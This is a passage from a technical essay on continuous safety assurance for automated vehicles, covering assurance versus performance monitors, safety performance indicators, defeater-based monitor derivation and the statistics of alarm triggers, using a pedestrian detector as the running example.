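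Mislabelled test images are a different problem, because the error is in the evidence. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images, and the labellers overlooked 100 who were partly hidden. The detector misses 80 of those 100 and 50 of the other 9,900. Engineers compare its output with the labels and calculate a miss rate of 0.5%, but the true rate is 1.3%.

The designers may know that some labels are wrong, which makes the error rate a known unknown, but not suspect that the errors concern hidden pedestrians. The operator sees only the final figure, and the car's sensors cannot reveal a mistake in last year's test. Correcting the test labels changes the estimate but does not make the car safer. If the training labels contain the same errors, the detector may have learned to ignore hidden pedestrians, and the developer also has to retrain it.

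The hardest case to classify is a rare interaction of familiar conditions. Suppose a detector normally misses 1% of pedestrians, 2% in low sun and 1.5% on wet roads. Engineers who assume the effects multiply would expect it to miss 3% in low sun on a wet road, but it misses 20% because glare reflects off the surface. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) counts both unknown factors and unknown combinations of known factors as unknown critical scenarios. Designers could in principle list every combination of known factors, but 30 factors that are each present or absent already give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

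The effect of this pair of conditions was a known unknown to designers who had listed the pair for testing, but an unknown unknown to those who assumed that the separate effects simply multiply, because their model had no term for the interaction. An operator might notice that misses cluster on bright mornings after rain without knowing why. The software could recognise both conditions and still not treat the combination as dangerous. Once engineers have found the interaction, they can add it to the tests, or keep the cars off the road in those conditions until they have fixed the problem.

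### Is assurance uncertainty a form of residual risk?

Nolte and colleagues restate assurance uncertainty as residual risk. They start from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. They then redraw Burton and Herd's diagram of the sources of uncertainty, replacing assurance uncertainty with risk.

This is useful in practice because whoever decides whether to release a car has to account for everything that might be wrong, including the safety argument. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a fleet will have 1 serious collision per 10 million km, but see a 10% chance that the true rate is 20 and a flaw in their tests hid it. The expected rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per 10 million km, so doubt about the argument almost triples the risk that should guide the release decision.

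The restatement loses information, though. Another fleet might have a long record that shows a rate of almost exactly 2.9. Both fleets have the same expected risk, but one good test of the fleet with the uncertain rate could show that its rate is 1, or that the operator should ground it at once. The other operator would learn very little from further tests, and could reduce the risk only by improving the cars or slowing them down. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) separates risk from uncertainty by drawing the risk as a value with a window of uncertainty around it. It adds that regulators often require an argument for confidence alongside the argument about risk.

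The restatement also depends on what "probability of harm" means in the road-vehicle definition of risk. If it means how often the car will actually hurt people, correcting mislabelled test images reduces the assurance uncertainty but leaves the risk unchanged. If it means the engineers' best estimate, the correction changes the risk as well. The estimate can also be too high, so a car with a weak safety argument may still be very safe.

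This kind of averaging does not work for unknown unknowns, because it requires a list of possible flaws and a probability for each, as in the calculation for the doubtful fleet. Burton and Herd quote Dow's condition that probability is measurable only if people know the range of possible outcomes. Engineers can add a margin for what they have not thought of, but they must choose its size by judgement.

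Nolte and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a car that passes a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who steps out between them. The car does this because its designers never specified hidden areas where people might be. Before anyone noticed the omission, an estimate based on the specified hazards would have left out this danger to pedestrians.

Nolte and colleagues want field evidence of underestimated risk to trigger a re-evaluation, which presupposes that estimated and actual risk can differ. The restatement is therefore reasonable for a release decision but less useful for choosing what to monitor. A framework described in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) assigns different monitors to known unknowns, unknown unknowns and assurance claim points.

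## How monitors of assurance differ from monitors of performance

The framework behind that assignment, from *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022), aims to keep autonomous systems safe as they age. Under this framework, a system should detect, while it runs, that it is exposed to a hazardous condition nobody foresaw. It should then react at once, and its makers should begin to redesign and update it.

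According to Denney and Pai, the framework treats dynamic assurance as the automated part of continuous assurance. A car that slows down by itself after an alarm is an example of dynamic assurance. An engineer who retrains the detector and rewrites the safety case a month later contributes to continuous assurance, but not to the dynamic part.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes three classes of monitor in the framework, which differ in the uncertainty they target.

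| Target | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Known knowns and known unknowns | The light level, which the designers listed as a variable |
| Unknown unknowns | A "pedestrian" moving at 25 km/h, which fits nothing in the developers' models |
| Assurance claim points | Whether the car runs the software version that engineers tested |

A known known is something engineers have identified and whose value they believe they know, such as the height of the camera above the road. The framework counts only the monitors for unknown unknowns and assurance claim points as monitors of assurance uncertainty, probably because a good safety argument already covers the known unknowns. If engineers claim that the detector works at any light level above 10 lux, a reading of 50 lux does not change the argument. But a reading of 2 lux means the car has left the conditions the claim covers, so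 a monitor for a known unknown can also expose a gap in the argument.

Abeywickrama and colleagues draw on the same framework but divide the monitors differently. Their assumption monitors check what designers assumed about sensor data and control loops, and mostly catch random disturbances such as noise and missing data. Their confidence monitors track a numerical score for each claim. A violated assumption or a score below a limit such as 0.95 reopens the claim for review, so even a burst of sensor noise can count against the safety argument.

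### Assurance claim points

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues) introduced assurance claim points to separate the argument about hazards from the confidence argument, which gives the reasons for trusting the hazard argument's steps. Mixing the two makes a safety case long and hides its gaps.

In a GSN diagram, an assurance claim point is a black rectangle on a link. It can mark three kinds of step:

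- **An inference.** The lower claims, if true, are enough to support the higher one. For the pedestrian detector, this means that sound development and good test results together justify believing SR1, the limit on missed pedestrians.
- **A use of context.** The stated context or assumption is right for this argument, as when the description of the streets matches the streets where the cars drive.
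- **A use of evidence.** The evidence is relevant and trustworthy enough to support the claim. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways test evidence can fail, including a faulty rule for deciding what counts as a pass, results corrupted before analysis, and testers who tried a different version of the system by mistake.

A confidence argument has to include grounds for believing a step in the safety argument, the doubts that remain, and the reasons those doubts are too small to matter. A monitor at an assurance claim point keeps checking part of this reasoning after the system is released.

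Context is the easiest to monitor because software can log the light, the weather and the car's location. Evidence is harder. Software can compare version numbers, but people have to relabel some of the images in a test set to find wrong labels. Inferences are the hardest because no sensor can measure whether a set of claims is sufficient. A collision while every lower claim still appears true is a strong sign that an inference has failed.

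### What each kind of monitor checks

A performance monitor checks how well a component or system does its task, while an assurance monitor checks whether the reasons for believing the system is safe still hold.

| | Performance monitor | Assurance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Outputs and behaviour, such as missed pedestrians | Anything the safety argument depends on, such as streets, software versions or error rates |
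| What it compares them with | The required or usual level of performance | A claim, an assumption or the reason for trusting a step |
| What an alarm means | The task is probably going worse than it should | A reason for believing the system safe is probably false or no longer applies |
| What silence means | The monitor found no shortfall in the situations it could judge | The monitor found no conflict with the parts of the argument it checks |

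An alarm from an assurance monitor means that nobody can currently justify a claim about the car's safety, so the operator has to act even though the car may not be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe missing evidence as a blind spot, and point out that evidence gathered later may support the claim or count against it. For example, if the car runs untested software, its makers have lost their evidence about the detector, but the detector may be better than before.

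A monitor's silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm otherwise. Suppose engineers think an assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and a monitor that never gives false alarms would have an 80% chance of exposing the error within a month. After a silent month, the chance that the assumption is false drops to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.9), or about 2%. If the monitor had only a 10% chance of exposing the error, the chance would still be about 9%. With no monitor, it would stay at 10%.

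A performance monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because ground truth is seldom available on the road. For example, a car might check for missed pedestrians by comparing its camera with its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If a parked van hides a child from both sensors, their readings agree and the monitor raises no alarm.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, now in its third edition as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires field data to be linked to claims. It distinguishes key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure performance in general, from safety performance indicators (SPIs), which relate to safety.

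*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives a test for telling monitors of assurance from monitors of performance. An SPI compares a measured value with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on the result. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. A metric that lacks a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator (KPI).

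Cornering smoothness is a key performance indicator (KPI) because it affects comfort but may be unrelated to crashes. Whether one camera can safely miss 1% of objects depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives, so the miss rate alone is not a safety performance indicator (SPI). It becomes one when the safety case claims, for example, that the front camera misses at most 2% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the operator checks the measured rate against that limit.

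SPIs can also measure people's work, for example through the number of maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs or serious defects per thousand lines of code. Aviation uses the term more narrowly, for metrics of operation and safety management.

An SPI differs from a safety monitor inside the car because many SPI violations are visible only in fleet-wide records. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. An incident in one car may be the one allowed or part of a trend, and only the fleet's history can help determine which it is.

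The threshold therefore has to allow for chance. If the operator rejects the claim at the second incident in 100 million km, it has a 26% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim for a fleet that exactly meets this limit. Waiting for the fourth incident reduces that chance to 2%, but the operator would then miss a fleet with twice the allowed rate 86% of the time.

UL 4600 also separates lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as pedestrians missed by a single sensor or unexpected activations of a fail-safe, give earlier warning. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions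 with later lagging results, and adjusting the leading indicators to match.

Whether a monitor gives early or late warning is separate from whether it concerns performance or assurance. A count of pedestrians missed by one camera is a leading measure of performance. A check for untested software also gives early warning, but of a problem in the safety argument. A collision rate is a lagging measure of performance, and it becomes a safety performance indicator (SPI) when the safety case includes a claim that the rate stays below a limit.

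Koopman and Kane hold that an SPI within its threshold supports the claim. Ratiu and colleagues stress that the claim can still be false, because an SPI detects only some of the ways a claim can fail. A large safety case also has too many claims for engineers to attach an SPI to each. The two positions are compatible, since support is weaker than proof, but these limitations mean that an operator can't rely fully on a dashboard with no warnings.

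Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the safety performance indicators (SPIs) themselves. One meta-SPI detects system-level losses, such as collisions, that happened without a violation of any SPI lower in the safety argument. Such a loss shows that the absence of violations was weaker evidence of safety than the operator thought. If every lower claim was true, the loss may also show that the argument was wrong to infer system safety from those claims.

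### Four combinations for the pedestrian detector

Suppose SR1 allows the detector to miss at most 2% of pedestrians. The safety case predicts the same miss rates as before: 0.2% by day, 5% at dusk and 1% overall, with one pedestrian in six appearing at dusk. It also claims that at most 35% of pedestrians will appear at dusk. At 35%, the detector would miss 1.9% of all pedestrians. People label a sample of recorded images to estimate how many pedestrians the fleet misses, while software logs the light level and the version installed in each car.

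| | The argument holds | The argument is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance as good as predicted, or better** | 1% missed, with tested software and the expected light | 0.6% missed, with unapproved software |
| **Performance worse than predicted** | 1.6% missed on dark winter evenings | 2.6% missed in a new district |

In the first case neither monitor raises an alarm. The operator can conclude that the detector is doing as well as predicted in the sampled conditions, and that the lighting and the software match the safety case. If the sample contains almost no fog, the operator cannot conclude that the detector works in fog. The operator also does not learn whether the labels in the original test were right, because neither monitor checks them.

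A fleet can perform well even when the argument for its safety is broken. For example, a technician installs an unapproved software version on 200 of the fleet's 1,000 cars. Over three dry summer weeks, those cars miss only 0.6% of pedestrians, so the performance monitor raises no alarm. The version check does, because the test results in the safety case come from different software. The three good weeks are evidence about the new version only in dry summer weather. The operator could restore the old version while engineers test the new one, and may well approve the new one later.

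The version check would matter more if the new software were worse. If those 200 cars missed 4% of pedestrians and the other 800 missed 1%, the fleet would miss 1.6%, assuming all the cars encountered the same number of pedestrians. That is below the 2% limit, even though the 200 cars would miss pedestrians at twice that limit. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to tie SPI data to the configuration they came from, which would reveal the difference between the two versions.

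Finding the affected evidence by hand can be slow in a large safety case. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues, 2022) proposes querying the safety argument to highlight evidence that a change has made invalid. Its example is a factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking.

People can also gradually invalidate a safety argument by trying to improve service. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, and illustrate it with an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the runway centreline. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, operators let the network stay in control after larger deviations than the safety case allows. Traffic moves faster and no aircraft veers off the runway, so the change seems successful, but a claim in the safety case is now false.

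A performance monitor can raise an alarm while the safety argument still holds. In December, 29% of pedestrians appear at dusk, and the detector misses 1.6% overall, which triggers a KPI alarm set at 1.5%. The safety case already accounts for both figures, because it claims a dusk share of at most 35% and limits the miss rate to 2%. Engineers may still want to improve the detector, since little of the margin is left.

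If the miss rate were also 1.6% in July, but only one pedestrian in six appeared at dusk, it would exceed the 1% predicted in the safety case, and the light could not explain the difference. The detector would still satisfy SR1, but the engineers' account of when it fails would probably be wrong. An operator who compared the miss rate only with the 2% limit would not notice this problem.

In the last case, the cars start to serve a district with a busy nightlife, where half of the pedestrians appear at dusk. The detector now misses 2.6%, above the limit. The problem shows up first in the light log. Among 300 pedestrians, about 150 appear at dusk instead of the expected 50, which is far too many to be chance. The detector misses about 8 of the same 300 people, against 6 at the limit, a difference that could easily be chance. Engineers would typically need to label about 1,600 pedestrians to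 show from the misses alone, with 95% confidence, that the detector exceeds its limit.

### Other meanings of the same terms

Some of these terms have other common meanings in neighbouring fields.

| Term | Meaning in continuous safety assurance | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Updating the evidence for a safety case during operation | Switching to a verified backup controller when the main one approaches a safety limit |
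| Assurance monitor | A check on the reasons for believing the system safe | A component that flags unusual inputs or predicts violations |
| Dynamic assurance | The automated part of continuous assurance | Adjusting safety margins to the situation in order to gain performance |

In work on aircraft and robots, runtime assurance often means a design in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one. According to *CUBICS* (2026), such architectures check safety constraints and trigger a protective action when the system might violate one, but they typically report only whether a constraint holds, not how confident anyone can be about the probability of failure. Abeywickrama and colleagues use "runtime assurance" to mean monitoring assumptions and updating the safety case. The two approaches can work together, since frequent unexpected switches to the backup controller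 would be a useful leading SPI.

Some researchers call an out-of-distribution detector, which compares an input with the data used to train or test a model, an assurance monitor. An image unlike that data challenges the safety argument only if the argument depends on images resembling the data. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses an out-of-distribution signal as only one input to an estimate of the probability that a taxiing aircraft is close enough to the centreline.

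*The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) uses "assurance monitor" to mean a component that predicts violations while the system runs. According to the paper, false alarms can trigger needless corrections and make a stable system unstable. An assurance monitor that only reports to engineers avoids this danger, but it does not protect people near the car in the meantime.

"Dynamic assurance" causes the most confusion because both meanings involve adaptation at runtime. In Weiss and Trapp's approach, for example, a car could drive faster on a dry, empty street. Trapp (2025) describes the goal as optimising utility while preserving safety. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* adds to the confusion by using "dynamic safety" as another name for the whole continuous process.

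Denney and Pai warn that trading safety against performance from one situation to the next can start practical drift. The warning is fair, but it does not rule out adjustments that the safety case already justifies, which might include a higher speed on dry, empty streets. Drift starts when operators or software go beyond what the safety case justifies, on the grounds that no accidents have happened.

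### One signal with two uses

One could argue that assurance monitors and performance monitors are not different devices, because one signal can serve both purposes. A draft of the UL 4600 standard gives this argument some support. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the draft required developers to use rates of missed objects and false detections as evidence that perception works acceptably. Any ordinary performance report would include the same rates.

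The objection applies even better to an experiment in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, in which a simulated car detects traffic cones at roadworks. The safety case's claim of adequate detection rests on a test in which the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. At runtime, the monitor flags every frame in which the model misses half or more of the nearby cones, and the flags lower confidence in the claim. The paper classes this as monitoring of assurance uncertainty, although the monitor only counts detection errors.

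The count alone is not enough to determine whether the claim is still true. If misses were independent, a model exactly as good as the test suggested would miss at least one of two cones in about 8% of frames, and the monitor would flag all of those frames. Yet the monitor would flag nothing if a model missed three of every ten cones in every frame, even though that miss rate is about seven times the rate in the test. The threshold may be suitable for detecting when a car has lost sight of most of a barrier. To check whether the model still finds 95.7% of cones, an engineer would do better to total the misses over many frames.

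Almost any quantity measures the performance of something, so the distinction between monitoring assurance and monitoring performance depends on what people compare the signal with and what they conclude from it. A software version number, for example, doesn't measure how well a detector works, but the share of cars with approved software measures how well the maintenance department performs.

In the aircraft example, Denney and Pai insist that operators must not change the definition of a failed handover when they let the neural network stay in control for longer. The count should still include every case that breaks the original requirement. If operators redefined failure to match the new practice, the count would fall and the performance report would look better, but the count would no longer test the claim in the safety case. To prevent this, engineers have to record which claim each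 signal tests and which threshold follows from that claim.

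## Deriving monitors from the safety argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the safety case to decide what to monitor. Before release, they go through each part of the safety argument and ask what could happen in operation that would give good reason to reject it. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater. The method leaves a record of which claim each monitor tests, whereas engineers often choose monitors from experience or from whatever data the vehicle already records.

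The method uses dialectic argument, in which engineers record the case against a claim beside the case for it. In a GSN diagram, a dotted arrow links a challenge to the claim, strategy or evidence it attacks. A challenge needs counter-evidence to be compelling. If engineers judge the challenge valid, they mark the element it attacks as defeated. At release, all the challenges are hypothetical because none of the counter-evidence exists yet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument.

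### From a claim to a trigger

The claim that the test platform represents the actual vehicle shows how the steps work:

1. Engineers select an element of the argument, here the claim about the test platform.
2. They ask what foreseeable event in operation would defeat it. A mechanic might fit a different processor.
3. They write the event as a challenge: someone has changed the vehicle since release.
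4. They name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge, which in this case is a vehicle change report.
5. They decide what to monitor, by what criterion to judge it, and what triggers a review. Here they monitor physical changes to the vehicle, the criterion is whether a change may affect the software's performance, and the trigger is notice of such a change.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine kinds of counter-evidence for the pedestrian detector and related parts of the safety case. Four of them show how varied the monitors are.

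| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in operation | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test rate by 10% |
| Observed operating context | Camera images from within the operational design domain | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar parameters | Images outside the test distribution |
| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
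| Software update | Version of the detection software | Any change to that software | An unapproved version is running |

The software trigger leaves little doubt, because a version is either approved or not. The calibration trigger is just as clear, but it checks a maintenance record rather than the camera. A camera knocked out of alignment the day after its calibration would keep passing this check for six months. The list also includes a monitor for drift in the camera's images, which could detect the misalignment.

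The trigger for unusual images is vaguer because it does not specify how many images must fall outside the test distribution. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Engineers who check each parameter separately will also miss unfamiliar combinations, such as low sun on a wet road.

The 10% margin for missed pedestrians comes from the test results. In the example, the detector did comfortably better in testing than SR1 requires, so the fleet can exceed the test rate by 10% and still satisfy SR1. If the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and SR1 allows 4, the trigger is 2.2. But the challenge, as written, is that the detector does not satisfy SR1, and a rate of 2.2 still satisfies it. That rate is evidence against the narrower claim that the test results predict performance on the road. Engineers could write a separate challenge for each claim,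 with a trigger at 2.2 for the claim about test results and at 4 for SR1.

Someone also has to count the pedestrians the car fails to detect. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) points out that a car cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian while it drives. The paper suggests proxies, such as the model's estimated uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. Alternatively, people can label recorded images.

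### False alarms from the rate trigger

Suppose nothing has changed and the fleet still misses 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles. If misses happen independently, the number in any 1,000 miles follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. Misses come in whole numbers, so the count exceeds 2.2 whenever it reaches 3:

P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 0.32

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day covers about 186 stretches of 1,000 miles daily. If the operator checked each stretch separately, it would get about 60 false alarms a day. If the true rate doubled, only 76% of stretches would set off the trigger, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a large change.

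Counting over a longer distance reduces the false alarms, but it does not make the trigger good at detecting a true 10% rise.

| Distance per count | False alarms if the rate is still 2 | Alarms if the rate has risen to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 32% | 38% |
| 10,000 miles | 28% | 44% |
| 100,000 miles | 8% | 48% |
| 300,000 miles | 0.7% | 49% |

The last column stays below 50% because a fleet whose true rate equals the trigger will land above it only about half the time. To catch more of these rises, the operator has to set the trigger lower than the rise it wants to detect. Suppose it accepts a false alarm in 5% of counts and wants to catch 80% of true 10% rises. The number of misses it should expect in each count is then approximately

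n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 620

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% and 80%. That is roughly 600 misses, or 300,000 miles, with the trigger about 7% above the test rate.

The fleet of 1,000 cars drives 300,000 miles in under two days, while a trial with 10 cars would need more than five months. Labelling may take longer than driving. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, people have to check about 60,000 pedestrians to find 600 misses.

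Large changes are much easier to detect. Over 5,000 miles the operator expects 10 misses. A trigger at 16 would give a false alarm 5% of the time and catch a doubled miss rate 84% of the time. An operator could therefore count misses over a short distance to catch sudden failures and over a long distance to catch slow decline.

These figures are optimistic because misses tend to cluster, for example on one foggy evening. If clustering doubles the variance of the count, the operator needs about twice the distance. The test rate is also only an estimate. With 200 misses in 100,000 test miles, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 2.3 per 1,000 miles, so the true rate may have been 2.2 all along. An alarm would then be a valid reason to doubt the test result, but engineers looking for a recent change would not find one.

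### Monitoring the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues apply the same kind of challenge to the use of safety performance indicators (SPIs), the metrics whose thresholds test claims in the safety case. An operator who relies on SPIs implicitly argues that engineers have defined enough of them, that people collect and analyse violations in time, and that the response prevents harm. Ratiu and colleagues wrote 11 challenges to this argument, including that no set of SPIs can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world.

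To look for evidence of these problems, they propose eight meta-SPIs. Besides the one for losses that no lower-level indicator predicted, they include monitors for these cases:

- An indicator for a high-level claim shows a violation, but no indicator below it did. Engineers need more indicators at the lower levels.
- An indicator shows another violation before engineers have finished analysing the previous one. The team is overloaded, and the operator has to take immediate precautions.
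- Engineers cannot find a conclusive cause for a violation, so the vehicle needs better diagnostics.
- Violations continue after the operator has restricted the fleet. It has to impose tighter limits, and perhaps ground the cars.

A badly chosen trigger could make these monitors misleading. With 60 false alarms a day, a team would not finish analyzing one before the next arrived, and there would be no cause to find. The meta-SPIs would then indicate an overloaded team and poor diagnostics, and the operator might restrict a fleet that was performing as predicted. None of the eight is designed specifically to detect false alarms, probably because UL 4600 treats a violated threshold as proof that the claim is false. Adding a meta-SPI that compares the number of alarms with the number expected by chance would help.

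### Choosing claims by expert doubt

In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) use experts' doubts to decide which claims in a large safety case need an SPI. Their example is a function that helps an automated car drive through construction zones.

The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which belief and disbelief in a claim can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is uncertainty. For each of the lowest-level claims, experts give a decision *D*, from 0 for rejection to 1 for acceptance, and a confidence *C*, from 0 to 1, for how much information they have to justify it. Then:

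belief = D − (1 − C)/2

disbelief = (1 + C)/2 − D

uncertainty = 1 − belief − disbelief = 1 − C

If *D* is so extreme that belief or disbelief would be negative, the method moves *D* to the nearest allowed value.

| Claim | D | C | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car first detects an object early enough to avoid it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| The controller's output is suitable for planning a collision-free path | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
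| The controller minimises errors and finds an optimal solution | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The control variables are well defined | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Engineers have analysed the car's behaviour in varied road conditions | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The method then combines these values upward through the argument. When a claim needs all the claims that support it, its belief is the product of their beliefs, and its disbelief is 1 minus the product of (1 − disbelief) for each supporting claim. The top claim, that the car gets through construction zones without colliding or running off the road, has a belief of 0.02, a disbelief of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.44.

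A domain expert sets a limit on uncertainty (0.2 in the example). Three of the five claims exceed it, and engineers look for defeaters of each. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even from good evidence. Engineers answer what they can with new evidence or argument, leave some doubts as residual, and define SPIs where only field data could resolve a doubt.

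The example yields four SPIs. One measures how often the car first detects an object with too little time left before a collision. Two measure how often a controller's output reaches its upper or lower limit. The last measures how often the car starts an emergency manoeuvre, apparently emergency braking, without having identified the situation. Their thresholds have names but no values yet.

Uncertainty is 1 − *C*, so the selection rule chooses among the lowest-level claims only by how well informed the experts say they are. It would miss a claim they firmly reject, with *D* = 0 and *C* = 1, because that claim has no uncertainty. Selecting every claim with a belief below 0.8 would fix this, and in the example it would add the claim about path planning. Neither rule would select a claim that the experts confidently but wrongly accept.

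### What the argument leaves out

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say their method is systematic and gives engineers a way to justify that they have enough monitors. It is systematic in that a reviewer can go through the claims one by one and ask why any of them lacks a monitor, which is much harder if engineers chose the monitors from experience. But the published diagram, a simplified extract, shows five challenges to an argument with ten claims. To show that their monitors are enough, engineers should also record why they found no challenge to a claim, because otherwise a reviewer cannot tell whether they looked for one.

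The second part is true only for dangers that the safety case covers. If the hazard analysis missed a danger, the argument contains no claim about it, so nobody writes a challenge. For example, a safety case with no claim about people trapped under the car would not lead engineers to monitor for them. Unstated assumptions cause the same problem. None of the nine monitors for the pedestrian detector checks whether people labelled the test images correctly, although the count of missed pedestrians might eventually expose labelling errors.

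Engineers can also overlook a challenge to a claim they did write down, because the method covers only foreseeable events. In the construction-zone example, one SPI counts late detections. A car that never recognises a closed lane might record no detection, and nothing would prompt it to brake. It could drive into the closure, as Waymo's cars did in 2026, without affecting any of the four SPIs.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) compare a defeater of an argument to a hazard in a system, and the systematic search for defeaters to hazard analysis. They leave the method for that search to later work. However, their notation lets a reviewer attach a general doubt, such as "some cases are missing", to the step that divides a claim into cases. The argument then stays incomplete until someone investigates. This makes engineers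 consider omissions but does not identify them.

Operators can partly compensate by monitoring symptoms that many causes might produce. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* acknowledges that engineers may overlook hazardous scenarios during development. It assigns a team to analyse, around the clock, every case in which a car in the fleet performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping. The SPI for emergency manoeuvres in unidentified situations has a similar purpose. Both work only if the car reacts to the danger. Incident reports, which are also on Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's list, can reveal some of the cases in which it does not.

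Schubert and colleagues propose adding a bottom-up search, in which the developers of each function list the ways it can fail. They note that systematic methods often contain implicit assumptions that these experts may spot. When engineers know about a gap but cannot yet close it, the University of York's *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits* suggests restricting operation at first and relaxing the limits as experience accumulates.

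### Evidence for the method

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate their method with a simplified vehicle. They planned to have independent engineers carry out case studies, and to observe the resulting monitors in operation. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the meta-SPIs, and Laxman and colleagues leave collecting field data to future work. The traffic-cone experiment in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* did run an SPI, but in a simulator that supplied the ground truth. The experiment tested how violations change confidence, but did not test whether engineers had chosen the right thing to monitor.

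Researchers could test this approach directly by giving two teams a safety case written before a known failure. One team would derive monitors from the argument, and the other would choose them from experience. The researchers could then compare how many of each team's monitors would have warned of the failure.

There is more evidence on whether people can find defeaters. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues wrote a 506-node argument for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, which took about 92 days of work. CERN's experts confirmed every defeater the team had found and added only a handful. This is encouraging, but the experts could add only defeaters they could think of, and a collider tunnel is a far more controlled environment than a city street.

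A smaller study suggests that people miss many defeaters. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), eight practitioners worked on safety arguments with help from a language model. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the model-only share would probably be higher today.

People also disagree about which defeaters are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two reviewers' ratings of machine-generated defeaters. For a cruise-control system, the reviewers gave the stated reason the same rating in 42 of 75 cases (56%), when chance would have produced about 57%. Chance agreement is high because most of the ratings were the top mark, but the result still suggests two teams could derive quite different monitors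 from the same argument.

Better records would at least let a later team see why an earlier one dismissed a challenge. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers mostly document defeaters ad hoc. They propose a card that records who raised the defeater, the reasoning behind it, where it applies, and what should prompt engineers to reconsider it. They have tried the card in two case studies and leave user studies to future work.

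## Monitors for foreseen uncertainties

Some monitors that engineers derive from a safety argument need weeks of fleet data, but others must give a result during a single trip or flight, while the vehicle can still slow down or stop. Many of these faster monitors measure known unknowns, which are conditions the designers listed without knowing their values in advance, such as the light level, an ocean current or dirt on a camera lens.

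### Checking a limit

The simplest of these monitors compares a reading with a limit. Researchers at NASA wrote several for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A camera on the wing supplies images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its direction and the runway's (the heading error). A simple controller uses both estimates to steer. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list 28 rules for this aircraft. One limits its operational design domain by the clock:

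T > 09:00 ∧ T < 14:30

where T is the local time and ∧ means "and".

Limits on single readings would be too strict for some signals, because a network's output can jump for a moment without affecting where the aircraft goes. Engineers therefore write many rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals behave over time. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, give a rule that tolerates brief departures from a range:

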